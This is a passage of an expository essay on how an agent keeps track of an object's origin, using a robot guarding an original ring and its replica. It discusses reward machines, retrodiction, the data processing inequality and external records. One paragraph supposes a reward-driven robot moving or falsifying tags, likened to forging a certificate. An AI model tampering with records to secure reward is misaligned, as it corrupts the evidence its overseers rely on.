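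Whoever writes the machine has to list the relevant events in advance, but people can become attached to things through events nobody listed. If the granddaughter wears the replica at her own wedding, she may come to treasure it for that, and the machine has no event for her wedding. The event "somebody puts the original in the left box" also assumes that the robot can tell which ring is the original at that moment. It can't tell a perfect replica from the original by looking, so the machine is only as reliable as whoever told the robot which ring was which.

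### Running the model backwards

A robot that has lost track of the original might try to work out the past from the present, which Rosas and colleagues call *retrodiction*. They want to help people who test AI systems in simulated worlds. A tester could start from a harmful outcome and run the simulation backwards to find out where things went wrong.

They call a model *reversible* if it can run from later states to earlier ones and still produce the same relation between actions and observations. If s is the state before an action a and s′ is the state after it, they prove that a model is reversible exactly when

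P(s | s′, all the agent's actions) = P(s | s′, a).

In other words, once you know the later state and the action that led to it, you learn nothing more about the earlier state from the agent's other actions. This is true whenever the agent only watches, and whenever the later state and the action together determine the earlier state. For example, the robot with the pack of cards would have a reversible model if it could only move the top card to the bottom or the bottom card to the top.

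Shuffling can break the condition. If the pack starts in a known order, its order before a shuffle depends on how many cards the robot had already moved, which can't be determined from the shuffled pack. If the pack starts in a random order, the condition holds despite the shuffling, but running the model back through a shuffle produces another random order. A reversible model gives possible pasts their correct probabilities, but that doesn't mean it can recover the one that happened.

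Retrodiction, or inferring the past from the present, is useful if the model has kept the origin. Suppose the robot's model distinguishes "original left" from "original right", and the robot has logged every time it swapped the rings. If an old photograph now shows that the ring on the right is genuine, the robot can run the swaps backwards to work out which ring the granddaughter wore in June. Even a model that isn't reversible can be run backwards if the robot has kept the whole sequence of its actions. The main drawback is the storage this record takes up.

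With the merged model, retrodiction fails. Let M be the merged state and y anything the robot observes afterwards. If the two placements were equally likely, the probability that the original went into the left box is

P(left | M, y) = ½ P(y | left) / (½ P(y | left) + ½ P(y | right)) = ½,

because the two histories are predictively equivalent, so P(y | left) = P(y | right). If one placement was likelier than the other, the answer is just the probability that the designer started with.

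This is a case of the *data processing inequality*, a theorem that processing data can't increase the information it carries about something else. The robot's full history carries one bit about the placement and the merged state carries none, so no calculation on the merged state can recover that bit. A robot could look up the placement in a log of its observations, but then the log would preserve the origin, and running the model backwards would add nothing.

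### Records outside the robot

A robot could write things down instead of relying on its memory, as people do. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of the page where she stops reading. When she sees the folded corner later, she knows she has seen that page unfolded, so she doesn't need to remember it. They prove that one can always drop at least one observation from a history containing an artifact without losing any information about what comes next.

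In another experiment, agents were trained to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Simple agents with fewer than 256 adjustable weights per action couldn't reach the goal in an unmarked grid, but reached it reliably when the shortest path was visible.

For the rings, the record could be a tag on each box. An engraving on the original would also work, but then the replica would no longer match it. Like the ledger that the robot could open, tags make the placement matter for prediction, so an exact predictive model has to keep it. Even a robot that has forgotten the placement can read the tags and earn 10.

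The robot's ability to write a tag isn't enough to produce this effect. If it tags the left box "original", it will later read "original" there whichever ring is inside, so the option of writing doesn't separate the two histories. A minimal predictive model therefore merges them before the robot can choose what to write. Either somebody else must make the record, a camera must make it automatically, or the robot needs another memory, such as a reward machine, until it has written the tag.

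The same reasoning applies to a false tag. A robot that saw the original go left and tagged the left box makes the same forecasts as one that saw it go right but tagged the left box. The model keeps the wording of the tag, but not whether it is true. If tags are wrong with probability e, below one half, a robot that follows them averages 10 − 8e, or 9.92 at an error rate of 1 per cent. Strictly, a tag that can be wrong isn't an artifact in Martin and colleagues' sense. They show that adding noise to an environment can remove all its artifacts, but leave open what an unreliable record guarantees.

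Deliberate falsehood is a bigger problem than error. A robot whose reward depends on the tags can move them, just as the robot in the previous section could forge a certificate. Martin and colleagues tested agents with a misleading path that led towards the goal and then turned away. Some simple agents with this path still did better than larger ones with no path, but none of the deep-network agents did. All these agents received a reward when they reached the goal, so they could learn how far to trust the path. The granddaughter's robot gets the same thanks for either ring, so it would never learn that a tag was false.

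The usual protection is to keep several records in places the robot can't reach. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a second record doesn't raise the average above 9.92, because the robot can only guess when the two disagree. The disagreement does show that one of them is wrong. With three records and a majority vote, the average rises to about 9.998.

### When the origin is already lost

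These methods work best together. A reward machine can record the placement as it happens and keep that record until the robot has sent a note to the granddaughter, her lawyer and her cousin. If an engineer later replaces the robot, the notes can be used to set the new robot's reward machine to the right state. Until then, the robot's memory can be used to check the notes. The reward-respecting conditions matter whenever somebody compresses the model, because the reward machine's one bit doesn't improve prediction, and an engineer who cared only about prediction would be right to delete it.

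None of these methods can restore an origin that was lost before the model was built. Suppose the robot arrives after the placement and no record survives. Each ring then has an expected reward of 6, so an information state would treat them the same. With no observed placement to set the reward machine's starting state, that state would be a guess that the robot treats as fact. Retrodiction gives each ring a 50% chance of being the original. Adding a new tag would be worse than adding none, because it would record a guess that later looks like evidence.

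Only old records could show which ring is which, and the robot can search for them. Finding out would raise the expected score from 6 to 10, so a search with one chance in twenty of success is worth 0.2. A robot whose goals still distinguish the original from the replica therefore has a reason to go through the grandmother's letters. If it finds nothing, it can give the granddaughter both rings and tell her that it doesn't know which is which. She would then certainly have the ring her grandmother wore, just as a collector who bought all 250 of MSCHF's fish would have the real one.
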